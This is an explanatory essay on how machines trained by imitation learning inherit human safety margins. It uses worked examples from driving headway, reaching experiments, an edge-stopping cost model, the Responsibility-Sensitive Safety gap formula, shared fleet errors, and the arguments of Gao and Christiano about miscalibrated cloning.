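# Human caution copied by machines with greater abilities

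## What does it mean to copy someone's caution?

Imitation learning trains a machine to act from recorded examples of someone else acting. Engineers use it where a task is easier to show than to program, and they have long applied it to driving. In the 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images and later drove across North America, as Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues recount in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018). The person whose behaviour is recorded is the demonstrator, and the machine that learns from the recording is the imitator. Textbooks often write "expert" and "learner" instead, which assumes the demonstration is good. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) also uses the more neutral "demonstrator" and "imitator".

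Demonstrators are usually people, and people act with caution. They leave room in traffic, carry hot pans slowly and reread a letter before posting it. How much caution suits them depends on how fast they react, how much they see and how much harm one slip can do. An imitator may differ from its demonstrator in any of these respects, so the caution it copies may be too much or too little for it.

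### A two-second gap

A driver on a motorway stays two seconds behind the car in front, a gap British drivers learn as a rule. *Tailgating and how to avoid it*, published by National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways, describes how to check the gap. The driver watches the car ahead pass a bridge or a sign and then recites "Only a fool breaks the two-second rule". A driver who reaches the same point before the end of the sentence is too close. Engineers call this kind of time gap headway. At 70 miles per hour, two seconds of headway is about 63 metres of road.

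Suppose engineers record this driver for some months and train a car on the recordings. The driver needs about a second to see a brake light and get a foot to the pedal, while the car needs, say, a fifth of a second. After training, the car also stays two seconds behind the car ahead.

A car that copies a driver's two-second gap may have copied her prudence, and so behave as if it too did not want to hit anyone. It may equally have copied an allowance for her slow reactions. National Highways explains that the gap has to cover thinking time as well as stopping time, and the car needs very little thinking time. A passenger could not tell which the car had copied, because the gap is two seconds either way.

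### Values, abilities and beliefs

How cautiously a person acts depends on what they value, what they can do and what they believe will happen. A driver following another car values arriving unhurt, but she also values arriving soon, or she would leave a ten-second gap. Her reflexes, eyesight and brakes determine what she can do in an emergency. She believes the road is dry and the car ahead will probably not stop suddenly.

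Bad weather makes it easier to see that values, beliefs and abilities are separate. National Highways advises drivers to at least double the gap on wet roads and to leave up to ten times as much on ice. A driver who drops back from two seconds to four in the rain does so because her tyres grip less, not because she has started to care more about her life. Beliefs can also change the gap by themselves. Someone who mistakes black ice for wet tarmac will leave a wet-road gap on ice, even though her values haven't changed. People can also be wrong about their own abilities. In the AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), drivers' average estimate of the thinking distance at 20 miles per hour was 19 metres, which is above the official guidance.

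Very different people can therefore keep the same two-second gap. One might be a retired man with slow reflexes and a relaxed attitude to risk, another a young woman with quick reflexes and a horror of accidents, and a third a commuter who is ordinary in both respects but wrongly thinks his brakes are worn. On a dry motorway in steady traffic, recordings of their speeds, distances and pedal positions would look much alike. The recordings would not include the reflexes, attitudes to risk or beliefs that led each driver to keep that gap.

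### Three ways to train the car

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which trains the imitator to predict what the demonstrator did in each situation. The recordings form a set $D$ of pairs, each with a situation $s$ (the two speeds and the distance, for instance) and the action $a$ that the driver took in it. The imitator has a policy $\pi_\theta$, a rule with adjustable numbers $\theta$ that gives a probability to every possible action. Training looks for the numbers that make the driver's recorded actions as probable as possible:

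$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

This quantity is the log-likelihood of the demonstrator's actions. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026) gives it in the same form and credits the method to Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN. If the driver braked and the policy had given braking a probability of 0.9, the score for that moment is about −0.1. If the probability had been 0.1, the score would be about −2.3. The formula doesn't include collisions or how quickly the car can stop. A car that shortened its following gap to 1.2 seconds because it could safely do so would score worse than one that stayed at two seconds.

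Behaviour cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally and that the correct action for a situation follows directly from the demonstrations, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states. A two-second gap may well be optimal for the driver, but that doesn't make it correct for the car, so the car's caution can be wrong even when it copies the driver perfectly. This problem differs from the one that textbooks mostly warn about, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) call covariate shift in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. In covariate shift, small errors add up until the imitator is in situations that the demonstrator never recorded, and it acts badly because it has no good example to follow.

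Reinforcement learning can do without the demonstrator. It needs a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes and so stands for what an agent values, and it trains the machine to collect the highest total score. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For the motorway car, engineers might give one point for every kilometre and take away a million for a crash, then let the car try out thousands of gaps in a simulator. It would settle on the gap that scores best with its own brakes and its own reaction time, and that gap could be well under two seconds.

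When a machine learns by trial and error instead of copying, the difficulty is in choosing the scores it learns from. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of deciding exactly how much more important pedestrians are than stop signs. If the penalty for a crash is too small, the car will tailgate competently. Gammelli and colleagues add that trial and error on a real machine can be costly or unsafe, which is one reason engineers use demonstrations.

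Inverse reinforcement learning goes back to the demonstrator, with a different aim. It infers a reward function from behaviour, so that the imitator can plan for itself. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Driving was soon a standard example. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cited it as a task where people find it hard to write down how to trade one aim against another, and they treated the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features:

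$$R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$$

In the motorway case, one feature $\phi$ might measure closeness to the car ahead, another the time lost, and another the harshness of the braking. The weights $w$ represent how much the driver minds each of them. The algorithm searches for weights under which her recorded driving is the best choice, or close to it. The car then plans its driving with those weights and its own reflexes, and it may keep a shorter gap than she did while acting on the same values.

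Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count it as a main attraction of the approach that a reward function is easier to transfer to another agent than a policy, because even slight changes in the environment can make a policy useless. They also warn that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so the recovered weights may not be the driver's. The driver's beliefs are unknown too. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) presents a method for inferring an observed agent's internal model of the world together with its rewards.

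In the example of the driver with the two-second gap, the method determines which parts of her caution the car copies. Behaviour cloning copies her values, reflexes and beliefs together, while reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward copies none of them. Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to copy her values without her reflexes.

### Over-caution and under-caution

A margin is the distance, time or probability that an agent keeps between itself and harm. A driver who stays two seconds behind the car ahead keeps a margin of time. A robot arm that stays ten centimetres from a glass keeps a margin of distance. A clerk who approves a payment only when she is 99 per cent sure of the account number keeps a margin of probability.

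To call a copied margin too wide or too narrow, one needs something to compare it with. A natural comparison is with the demonstrator's own choice under changed circumstances: what would this demonstrator do with the imitator's abilities? Over-caution is a margin wider than the demonstrator would then choose, and under-caution is a margin narrower than that. In symbols, let $m(v, c)$ be the margin that a person with values $v$ would choose if she had abilities $c$, and let $d$ stand for the demonstrator and $i$ for the imitator. A perfect copy keeps the margin $m(v_d, c_d)$. The copy is over-cautious if

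$$m(v_d, c_d) > m(v_d, c_i)$$

and under-cautious if the inequality runs the other way. The values are the demonstrator's on both sides. Her beliefs stay as they were too, except where the new abilities would change them. She has to know what she can now do, and somebody who can see further will naturally believe different things about the road ahead.

If he had the car's reflexes, the retired man might shorten his gap to one second, since most of it was there to make up for his slowness. The young woman was already quick and hates risk, so she might shorten hers by only a few tenths of a second. A car that copies his two-second gap is therefore much more over-cautious than one that copies hers, although the two cars drive identically. The commuter would also shorten his gap once he knew accurately how well his brakes worked.

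Copying can just as easily produce too little caution. National Highways notes that heavy goods vehicles need longer time gaps to stop safely. If engineers trained a self-driving lorry on recordings of someone driving a small car, it would keep a two-second gap, even though the same driver would leave a longer one in a lorry.

The test measures a copy against one person's values, and those values may be bad. Suppose a reckless driver habitually leaves a margin of half a second, and a car with exactly his abilities copies him. That car is neither over-cautious nor under-cautious in this sense, but it is too dangerous to ride in. Whether the margin is acceptable to other people on the road is a separate question from whether the car copied it accurately.

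### Speed, perception and reach

Three differences in ability matter most for safety margins. One is speed. An agent that reacts faster can wait longer before responding to a danger, so it often needs a smaller margin.

Perception covers what the agent can sense and how well it understands what it senses. Osa and colleagues point out that a person who shows a robot how to handle objects often has much richer sensory information than the robot, while the robot may record what it does sense more accurately and at a higher rate. In their example, a person walks around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not detect. The robot learns the detour but not the reason for it, so it keeps making the detour after the obstacle is gone. The opposite danger is that the robot squeezes through a gap because the person did, even though the person could see that the gap was clear and the robot cannot.

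Reach is how much one agent, or one policy run in many copies, can affect before anyone can correct it. A driver who misjudges a junction endangers the people there. If a company installs one policy in ten thousand cars, the same misjudgement can occur at junctions all over a country on the same morning, before an engineer has read the first report. Likewise, an office worker who deletes the wrong file usually notices after one or two, but a program that copied her habits could delete a whole archive in that time. A fast machine tends to have greater reach as well, so although its speed often allows a narrower margin, its reach usually calls for a wider one.

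An imitator can therefore be better than its demonstrator in one respect and worse in another. The car with the two-second gap reacts faster than the driver who taught it, but it may see less well when facing a low sun, and it may not treat a ball rolling into the road as a sign that a child may follow. The gap it copied is probably wider than necessary on a clear motorway, while the speed it copied may be too high on a street of parked cars outside a school.

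## How does the right safety margin depend on what an agent can do?

People generally leave a larger safety margin when they have less control over their movements. Psychologists have measured how closely people's margins match their control, mostly by paying them to hit targets on a screen.

### Pointing for money

Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy designed a well-known task of this kind. Their subjects had to touch a green circle on a screen with a quick hand movement, and a hit earned 100 points. A red circle of the same size, about 9 millimetres in radius, was next to the green one and usually overlapped it. Subjects lost 100 points for touching the red circle in some rounds and 500 in others.

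Nobody can place a hurried finger exactly. Someone who aims at the middle of the green circle will sometimes touch the red one, while someone who aims far from the red circle will often miss the green one as well. The best aim lies somewhere between, and it lies further from the red circle for a person whose touches scatter more widely. To find it, a person needs some sense of her own scatter. The subjects seemed to have one. They moved their aim as the penalties and positions changed, and they won between 92.0 and 106.9 per cent of what the best possible aim would earn on average, as Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, report. (A lucky run can take a score above 100 per cent.)

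Other experiments support this. In *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, subjects shifted their aim away from the penalty by similar amounts whether it lay above, below, left or right of the target. In *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles* (Hudson, Wolfe and Maloney, 2012), people reached around an obstacle they could not see, and their movements agreed well with those of an ideal planner that has the same unsteadiness as the person and allows for it. People can also take more time to be more accurate. When Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007) made a target lose value over time, 13 of their 16 subjects balanced speed against accuracy about as well as their motor ability allowed.

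The pattern holds for whole bodies too. In *Inverse hysteresis effects in a real and virtual environment*, people passed under a horizontal bar, either upright or ducking. They started to duck at higher bars when they ran than when they walked, presumably because a runner's head bobs more. The margin also depends on the consequences of a mistake. According to *Perceiving action boundaries for overhead reaching in a height-related situation*, adults and even infants judge a gap more conservatively if a mistake would make them fall than if it would only get them stuck. *Perceptual uncertainty and action consequences independently affect hand movements* separated the effects of uncertainty and consequences. The experimenters made an obstacle harder to judge by covering one of the subject's eyes, and made mistakes less serious by using a mirror. Each change on its own affected the path of the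 hand.

Drivers face a similar choice when they pick a speed. In the psychologist Ray Fuller's task-capability model, a driver's capability comes from her reflexes, training and experience, and it drops when she is tired, drunk or upset. The demand of the task depends on the road, the weather, the traffic and, above all, her speed. If demand exceeds capability, she loses control, and only luck or another driver's quick action prevents a crash. Fuller proposed that drivers keep the difficulty of the task within a range they find comfortable, mainly by changing speed. In his studies, people's feelings of risk followed their ratings of difficulty almost perfectly, but not their estimates of the chance of a crash.

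If Fuller is right, a driver can keep a safety margin that suits her ability without knowing any accident statistics. She slows down when driving starts to feel hard, and how hard it feels depends on her skill. Critics object that the theory is difficult to test, since almost any change of speed can count as a return to the preferred level of difficulty. Still, it explains why a novice and a rally driver choose different speeds on the same bend without calculating anything.

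### Where people misjudge themselves

High scores in the pointing task are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they look. Zhang and colleagues simulated a subject who earned 97 per cent of the maximum despite misjudging the pattern of her own touches. She knew how widely they scattered, but she believed they were spread evenly over a disc, when they were actually densest in the middle and thinned out towards the edges.

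Zhang and colleagues therefore tested more directly what people know about their own scatter. They trained 18 people to hit targets under time pressure, then repeatedly showed them a rectangle and a circle and asked which would be easier to hit. Everyone's touches scattered more vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44, so an upright rectangle was easier to hit than the same rectangle on its side. Hardly anyone's choices reflected this difference. Ten people chose as if they knew roughly how large their scatter was, though most of them treated it as equal in all directions. The other eight more or less picked the shape with the larger area, as if their scatter were far wider than it was.

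Drivers tend to overrate their own skill. In a survey that the psychologist Ola Svenson published in 1981, 93 per cent of American students and 69 per cent of Swedish students rated themselves more skilful than the median driver. In Fuller's model this is dangerous, because a driver who overrates her capability doesn't notice how close the demands of the task have come to it.

It can be hard to tell whether someone has misjudged her ability or likes risk. In *Does risk-sensitivity transfer across movements?*, people moved a cursor as close as they dared to the edge of a virtual cliff, either by reaching with an arm or by leaning with the whole body. They scored more points the closer they got and lost points if they went over. They went closer than would have maximized their average score, and closest when leaning. To find out why, O'Brien and Ahmed (2015), in *Threat affects risk preferences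 in movement decision making*, asked 20 people to choose between targets of various widths and prizes. Neither a taste for larger prizes nor a distorted view of probabilities consistently explained why people took more risk when leaning. O'Brien and Ahmed suggest that people may have underestimated how much they wobble.

Drivers often take more risk when better equipment lets them do more, which researchers call risk compensation. The standard example comes from Munich in the 1980s, where Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a company's taxis, some with anti-lock brakes and some without. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. Over three years, the two groups of taxis had about the same number of accidents. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers, without knowing which brakes a taxi had, noted that drivers with anti-lock brakes cornered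 more sharply and kept to their lanes less exactly.

The taxi drivers adjusted their margins to their abilities, but they seem to have used the whole improvement to drive harder, and none of it to be safer. This may be true only of people who earn more by driving faster. To judge whether they went too far, we need some idea of how much of an improvement a sensible agent would use this way.

### Stopping short of an edge

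Suppose an agent has to stop near an edge, and the closer it stops the better. A ski jumper faces a similar problem, since she jumps farthest if she takes off right at the end of the ramp. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* uses this example and finds that people plan such movements badly when an error on one side is worse than an error on the other. The best plan is nevertheless easy to work out.

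The agent aims to stop $x$ metres from the edge, so $x$ is its margin. It never stops exactly where it means to. Its error follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of $s$ metres, and a more skilful agent has a smaller $s$. Every metre of margin costs $c$, and going over the edge costs $L$. The average cost of one attempt is

$$C(x) = c\,x + L\,\Phi(-x/s)$$

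where $\Phi(-x/s)$ is the probability that the error carries the agent over the edge. One more metre of margin always costs $c$. It also lowers the chance of a fall, by a lot near the edge and by very little further back. The best margin is the point where the two effects balance, and setting the derivative of $C$ to zero gives it:

$$x^* = s\sqrt{2\ln\frac{L}{c\,s\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

The formula applies as long as a fall is bad enough to make the logarithm positive. As in the previous section, $L$ and $c$ stand for the agent's values and $s$ for its ability.

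Suppose an agent loses 1 unit for each metre it stays back from the edge and 1,000 units if it falls. A clumsy agent, with $s = 1$ metre, should stop 3.46 metres from the edge, while a skilled agent, with $s = 0.1$ metres, should stop 0.41 metres away. The clumsy agent's margin is about eight and a half times as wide, even though both agents want the same things.

Values affect the margin much less here than ability. If the clumsy agent regarded a fall as a thousand times worse, a loss of a million units, it would move back only from 3.46 metres to 5.08. The chance of a large error drops so steeply under a bell curve that a little extra distance makes a fall much less likely.

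The skilled agent falls less often even though it stands much closer to the edge, about once in 43,000 attempts compared with about once in 3,700 for the clumsy agent. It chooses to be safer because a few centimetres of margin reduce its risk as much as half a metre does for the clumsy agent. To match the clumsy agent's accident rate, it could have stood 0.35 metres from the edge. An ideal agent with better control therefore uses most of the improvement to narrow its margin and the rest to lower its risk. By this standard, the Munich taxi drivers compensated too much, unless the extra fares were worth it to them.

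If each agent copies the other's margin, the average costs per attempt come out as follows.

| | Stops 3.46 m from the edge | Stops 0.41 m from the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsy agent ($s$ = 1 m) | 3.7 | 342 |
| Skilled agent ($s$ = 0.1 m) | 3.5 | 0.4 |

The skilled agent that copies the wide margin wastes about 3 units on every attempt. The clumsy agent that copies the narrow margin falls on 34 per cent of its attempts and loses about 339 units more than it needed to, over a hundred times as much. The loss from over-caution grows steadily, by one unit for each extra metre, while under-caution puts the agent on the steep part of the bell curve, where the chance of a fall rises quickly. The clumsy agent loses 0.7 units if it stops one metre too far back and 5.7 if it stops one metre too close.

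An engineer who doesn't know how skilled an imitator is should therefore prefer the wider of two margins. But if the wider margin is overcautious and wastes 3 units per attempt, about 330 attempts waste as much as one fall would lose, and a machine may make that many in a morning.

These results assume that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors almost impossible. But a robot that is usually accurate to the centimetre may make a very large error when its camera ices over or a program crashes. Suppose the skilled agent has its usual accuracy on 99 attempts out of 100, but is as unsteady as the clumsy agent on the other one. At its earlier best margin of 0.41 metres, it would now fall about once in 290 attempts instead of once in 43,000. Its best margin becomes 1.66 metres, four times as wide.

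If the agent doesn't know about its rare lapses and stops at 0.41 metres, it loses an average of 3.9 units per attempt. It would have lost 3.5 if it had copied the clumsy agent's 3.46 metres. One lapse in a hundred is enough to make the copied human margin better than the one the agent's ordinary accuracy seems to justify.

An agent's values also matter more when its errors have heavier tails, meaning that a larger share of them are very large. Suppose the chance of overshooting by more than $x$ metres is inversely proportional to the cube of $x$, so that doubling the distance divides the chance by eight. An agent that came to regard a fall as a thousand times worse would then make its margin 5.6 times as wide. Under the bell curve, the same change in values made the clumsy agent's margin only one and a half times as wide.

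### Reaction time and brakes

The driver with the two-second gap is in a harder position than an agent at an edge, because the thing she might hit is moving and may brake without warning. Engineers at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, worked out the shortest safe gap as part of a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give it as

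$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

$v_r$ is the speed of the car behind and $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front. The car behind needs $\rho$ seconds to react, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at $a$ during that time. It then brakes at $b_r$ or more, while the car in front brakes at no more than $b_f$. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before its driver reacts, and the third is the distance it needs to brake. The last term is subtracted because the car in front also travels some distance before it stops. The bracket with the plus sign means a negative answer counts as zero.

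Under the rules, when the gap becomes shorter than this, the driver must react within $\rho$ seconds and then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the worst that can happen in that interval, so the car behind cannot hit the car in front. The same reasoning applies each time the gap becomes too short, so the proof covers the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the proof with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion, and also proves that the model is optimal in the direction of travel.

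Take two cars at 30 metres per second, about 67 miles per hour. The car behind brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the car in front at 8, and for simplicity neither accelerates. For a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the safe gap is

$$45 + 75 - 56.25 = 63.75 \text{ metres.}$$

At that speed, this is a headway of 2.1 seconds, very close to the two-second rule British drivers learn. A reaction time of 1.5 seconds is cautious but realistic. Jami, Razzaghpour and colleagues (2022), in *Augmented Driver Behavior Models for High-Fidelity Simulation Study of Crash Detection Algorithms*, cite a measured 95th-percentile time of 1.6 seconds, so only one driver in twenty is slower.

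A machine that reacts in 0.2 seconds travels 6 metres before braking, compared with the driver's 45, and its safe gap is 24.75 metres, or 0.8 seconds. If it copies the driver's two-second gap, more than half of that distance is unnecessary. But 18.75 of the 24.75 metres are needed because the car in front can stop in a shorter distance, so even a machine that reacted instantly would have to leave that much room.

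Whoever sets the machine's gap therefore has to know how hard it can brake as well as how fast it reacts. A self-driving lorry that reacts in 0.2 seconds but brakes at only 4 metres per second squared needs 62 metres to stop, almost the same as the human driver of the car. If it copied her gap, the gap would be about right, but only because the lorry's quick reactions happen to make up for its weak brakes. A person driving the same lorry would need 101 metres.

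The calculation also depends on an assumption about how hard the car in front can brake. If it can brake at 10 metres per second squared rather than 8, both the person and the machine need another 11 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the driver behind can't know the exact figure. If she assumed the car in front might stop dead, she would have to leave 120 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. They conclude that regulators should decide which assumptions are reasonable. They also accept that the figures can differ between people and machines, since a machine usually reacts faster and can brake more effectively than a typical driver.

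This formula gives a timid and a reckless driver the same gap if they have the same reflexes and brakes, because unlike the edge model, it does not weigh injury against lost time. Preferences affect an earlier step, when somebody decides how hard the car in front might reasonably brake. *Vision Zero* (2019) describes the scheme as a formal version of how people understand caution. One aim of the scheme is to avoid over-defensive driving, which would block traffic.

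### A blocked view

Drivers on residential streets often keep a safety margin by driving more slowly. Parked cars hide the pavement, and a child may step out from behind one. The driver needs to be able to stop before reaching the child.

Suppose that distance is 10 metres and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. At speed $v$ and with reaction time $\rho$, the car stops within 10 metres if

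$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7} \le 10$$

With a reaction time of 1 second, the highest safe speed is 6.7 metres per second (about 15 miles per hour). With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, it is 10.5 metres per second (24 miles per hour). Even a machine that reacted instantly could not safely go faster than 11.8 metres per second (about 26 miles per hour), because the car still has to brake.

Shortening reaction time helps less and less as it approaches zero, and after that only seeing further helps. If the driver could see the child 20 metres away, she could safely drive at 11.1 metres per second even with her reaction time of 1 second. She might detect the child that early by noticing a pair of feet under a parked van or a ball rolling out between two cars.

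Suppose a machine learns from this driver and copies her speed, but does not notice feet or understand what a ball implies. It drives at 11.1 metres per second and recognises the child only when she steps out 10 metres ahead. Although it reacts five times as fast as the driver, it would still be travelling at 3.9 metres per second, about 9 miles per hour, when it reached the child. The speed was safe for the driver because she read the street well. An engineer who compared only reaction times would have expected the machine to be over-cautious.

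A machine can also see better than its demonstrator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that automatic sensors can monitor every direction at once without lapses, but a parked van also hides a child from them. A sensor at the front corner of the car might see past the van a little sooner than the driver can, which would let the machine go a little faster.

Whether to allow for a hidden child stepping out is a matter of judgement. A car's reflexes and brakes only determine how fast it can safely go if a child might. A car that prepared for the worst behind every obstruction would hardly move, so the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety let it assume that a hidden pedestrian will not suddenly cut in front of it. The calculation above doesn't make that assumption, and a careful driver wouldn't make it outside a school.

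### Many acts and many copies

Some risks are small enough for one person to ignore. If an act causes an accident once in a million times, someone who does it 1,000 times a year will cause, on average, one accident every thousand years. A fleet of machines that does it ten million times a year will cause, on average, ten accidents a year.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate the risk of a fatal accident at one in a million per hour of human driving. They think society will only accept self-driving cars that are a thousand times safer, with one fatal accident in a billion hours. A fleet that drove ten million hours a year would average ten fatal accidents a year at the human rate and one every hundred years at the lower rate.

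The number of machines is not by itself a reason for each one to keep a wider margin than a person would. In the edge model, ten million attempts multiply both the harm from falls and the benefit lost to margins by ten million, so the best margin stays the same. Ten accidents in ten million acts is the same rate as one in a million. But the public and the courts may judge the ten more harshly when one company is responsible for all of them, which gives the company a reason to be more careful than its customers would be.

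Accidents become more likely when machines running the same policy share their errors. Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, so they can make up for each other's errors. Suppose a driver misjudges a junction once in a thousand times, and the oncoming driver fails to compensate once in a thousand times. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in a million times. But if both cars run the same policy and the same low sun confuses them, the second car may fail every time the first one does, which would raise the risk to one in a thousand. Over ten million such encounters, that would mean 10,000 accidents instead of ten.

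Shared errors also happen all at once. Suppose two fleets each average ten accidents a year. In the first, accidents are independent, and the fleet has between four and sixteen of them in about 96 years out of 100. The second has no accidents in 999 years out of 1,000, but in the remaining year a flaw in the common software causes 10,000. Engineers who run the first fleet can study each crash and correct the policy before many more follow. Those who run the second have no crashes to study until the flaw causes thousands, and a long clean record is little evidence of whether the flaw exists.

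Accidents that happen together can do more harm than the same number spread over a year. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2017), in *Collective behavior and emergent risks*, simulated a three-lane road on which hackers stop all the self-driving cars at the same moment. When half of the cars were self-driving, the peak flow of traffic dropped by nearly 60 per cent, and on busier roads traffic stopped altogether. Flow dropped sharply once the stopped cars made up more than 10 to 20 per cent of the total. Drivers can change lanes to get around one stopped car, but if enough cars stop, some will end up side by side and block every lane. A fault in shared software that stopped the same cars would have the same effect.

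An agent with greater reach can also do more damage with a single slip. If a program wipes a thousand files where a clerk would have lost one, $L$ in the edge model is a thousand times larger, while $c$ stays the same because checking the instruction first takes no longer. The skilled agent's best margin then grows from 0.41 metres to 0.55, still far less than the 3.46 metres that is best for a clumsy person facing the ordinary loss. But if the skilled agent also has a lapse once in a hundred attempts, its best margin is 4.07 metres, wider than the clumsy person's.

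## What does exact copying do to caution when abilities differ?

A margin of distance is easy to see and measure, but much everyday caution consists of finding out more before acting, such as by looking twice, asking a colleague or checking a sum. How often a person does this depends on what she already knows. Behaviour cloning copies how often she checks, even though the imitator may know much more or much less than she does.

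### Acting on a guess

In a 2021 post, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, the AI researcher Leo Gao argues that a cloned model will be overconfident where it knows less than its demonstrator and underconfident where it knows more. An agent is miscalibrated if its confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

In an invented example, a shop clerk sends parcels to regular customers, 70 per cent of whom want them delivered to their home and 30 per cent to their office. She always knows which address to use from chatting with the customers, so she never has to ask. Engineers train a model on the orders and her address labels, but these records leave out the chats, and the orders contain no clues to the right address.

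Let $x$ be the label and $h$ the hidden fact, which is where the customer wants the parcel. The best possible prediction of the clerk's label is

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

For the home address this gives 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.7. A perfect imitator therefore writes the home address on a random 70 per cent of labels and the office address on the rest. Gao points out that drawing a label from $P(x)$ is equivalent to guessing $h$ and then acting as if one had observed it. The model need not go through those two steps internally.

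The model's label is right with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so 42 parcels in 100 go to the wrong address. Suppose each misdirected parcel costs the shop 20 units and a phone call costs 1. The shop then loses an average of 8.4 units per order. It would lose 6 if the model always wrote the home address, and 1 if the model always rang the customer. A clerk who had only the order in front of her would ring, but the model never does because it copies a clerk who never rang. The model is therefore under-cautious.

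One guess can also lead to further errors. A sequence model, which predicts each item from the ones before it, can mistake its own actions for evidence about its task. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls this a delusion. In the records, the clerk wrote an office address on a label only when she knew the customer was at the office. If the model guesses an office address, it may then book a weekday delivery and tell the courier to ask at reception.

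Gao worries most that this happens silently. Engineers can try to give the model everything the demonstrator knew, but if they forget something, the model guesses without any sign that information is missing.

### Checking what one already knows

Now suppose the model has a database of every customer's preferences, while the clerk is new and has to ring 30 of every 100 customers. The model also rings about 30, although it already has their answers. Gao says such a model gathers information it doesn't need and then discards it, so its decisions are no better than the human's. In the shop this wastes 30 units per 100 orders, whereas the guessing model lost 840. Gao considers this error generally less dangerous, though it wastes resources and may lead people to underestimate what the model can do.

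The same errors can occur when the imitator and the demonstrator have identical information. In Gao's example, both can use a calculator for a small fee, but one is better at mental arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calculator costs 1 unit and a wrong answer costs 20. The calculator is then worth using when the chance of a mistake is above 5 per cent. The person gets 1 per cent of additions and 40 per cent of multiplications wrong, so she uses the calculator only to multiply.

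A model that gets 30 additions in 100 wrong copies her and adds without the calculator, so it loses an average of 6 units per addition when using the calculator would have taken only 1. Another model gets only 1 multiplication in 100 wrong, but it also copies her and uses the calculator, which takes 1 unit each time to avoid an average loss of 0.2. An unnecessary check wastes at most the units it takes, but skipping a check can lose as much as the mistake it would have prevented.

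### The robot that should always fail

In *Against mimicry*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does that. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For instance, it will not scheme to take over the world unless its user would.

Christiano thinks some obvious objections have answers. The user can demonstrate by remote control, so that she and the machine have the same possible outputs. If she is bad at the task, another AI can help her demonstrate it. If she sees things the machine doesn't, the machine can predict her behaviour from its own sensor readings. Gao's argument casts doubt on this last answer, since the model in the shop predicts behaviour in this way.

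Christiano's own objection is that a machine may be unable to do what the human does. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. In the other 5 per cent, the pile collapses. A robot can stack the blocks only by taking 10 seconds, but it can knock them over just as she does. To find the best copy, one can use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

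$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r \,\|\, h) = \sum_b r(b)\,\ln\frac{r(b)}{h(b)}$$

Here $r(b)$ is the probability that the robot shows behaviour $b$, and $h(b)$ is the probability that the human does. If the robot always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, even once in a million attempts, the divergence is infinite, because the human never does. By this measure, the robot best copies a human who succeeds 95 per cent of the time by always failing. With the robot's hands, she would presumably take 10 seconds too, but exact copying rules out the extra time.

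Behaviour cloning minimises the divergence in the other direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h \,\|\, r)$. Because the robot never stacks the blocks in 3 seconds, this divergence is infinite whatever it does, and so doesn't favour any behaviour over another. Suppose the robot manages a fast stack by luck once in 1,000 attempts. The divergence is then 6.36 nats if it fails on all the others, and 6.40 if it fails on half of them and stacks slowly on the other half, so behaviour cloning still slightly favours failing on all of them.

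A defender of imitation can reply that the robot in this example is a poor predictor or has had too little data. A good predictor would learn as much of what the human does as it can. On this view, wanting the robot to find its own way of stacking is just wishing for an AI that is both capable and safe, and imitation is meant for use until someone can build one.

The reply works well for text or remote-control commands, which a machine can produce as easily as a person. It does not help when the robot's hands are too slow, because more recordings will not make them faster. It also does not help in the shop, where the model already predicts the clerk as well as anyone could from the orders.

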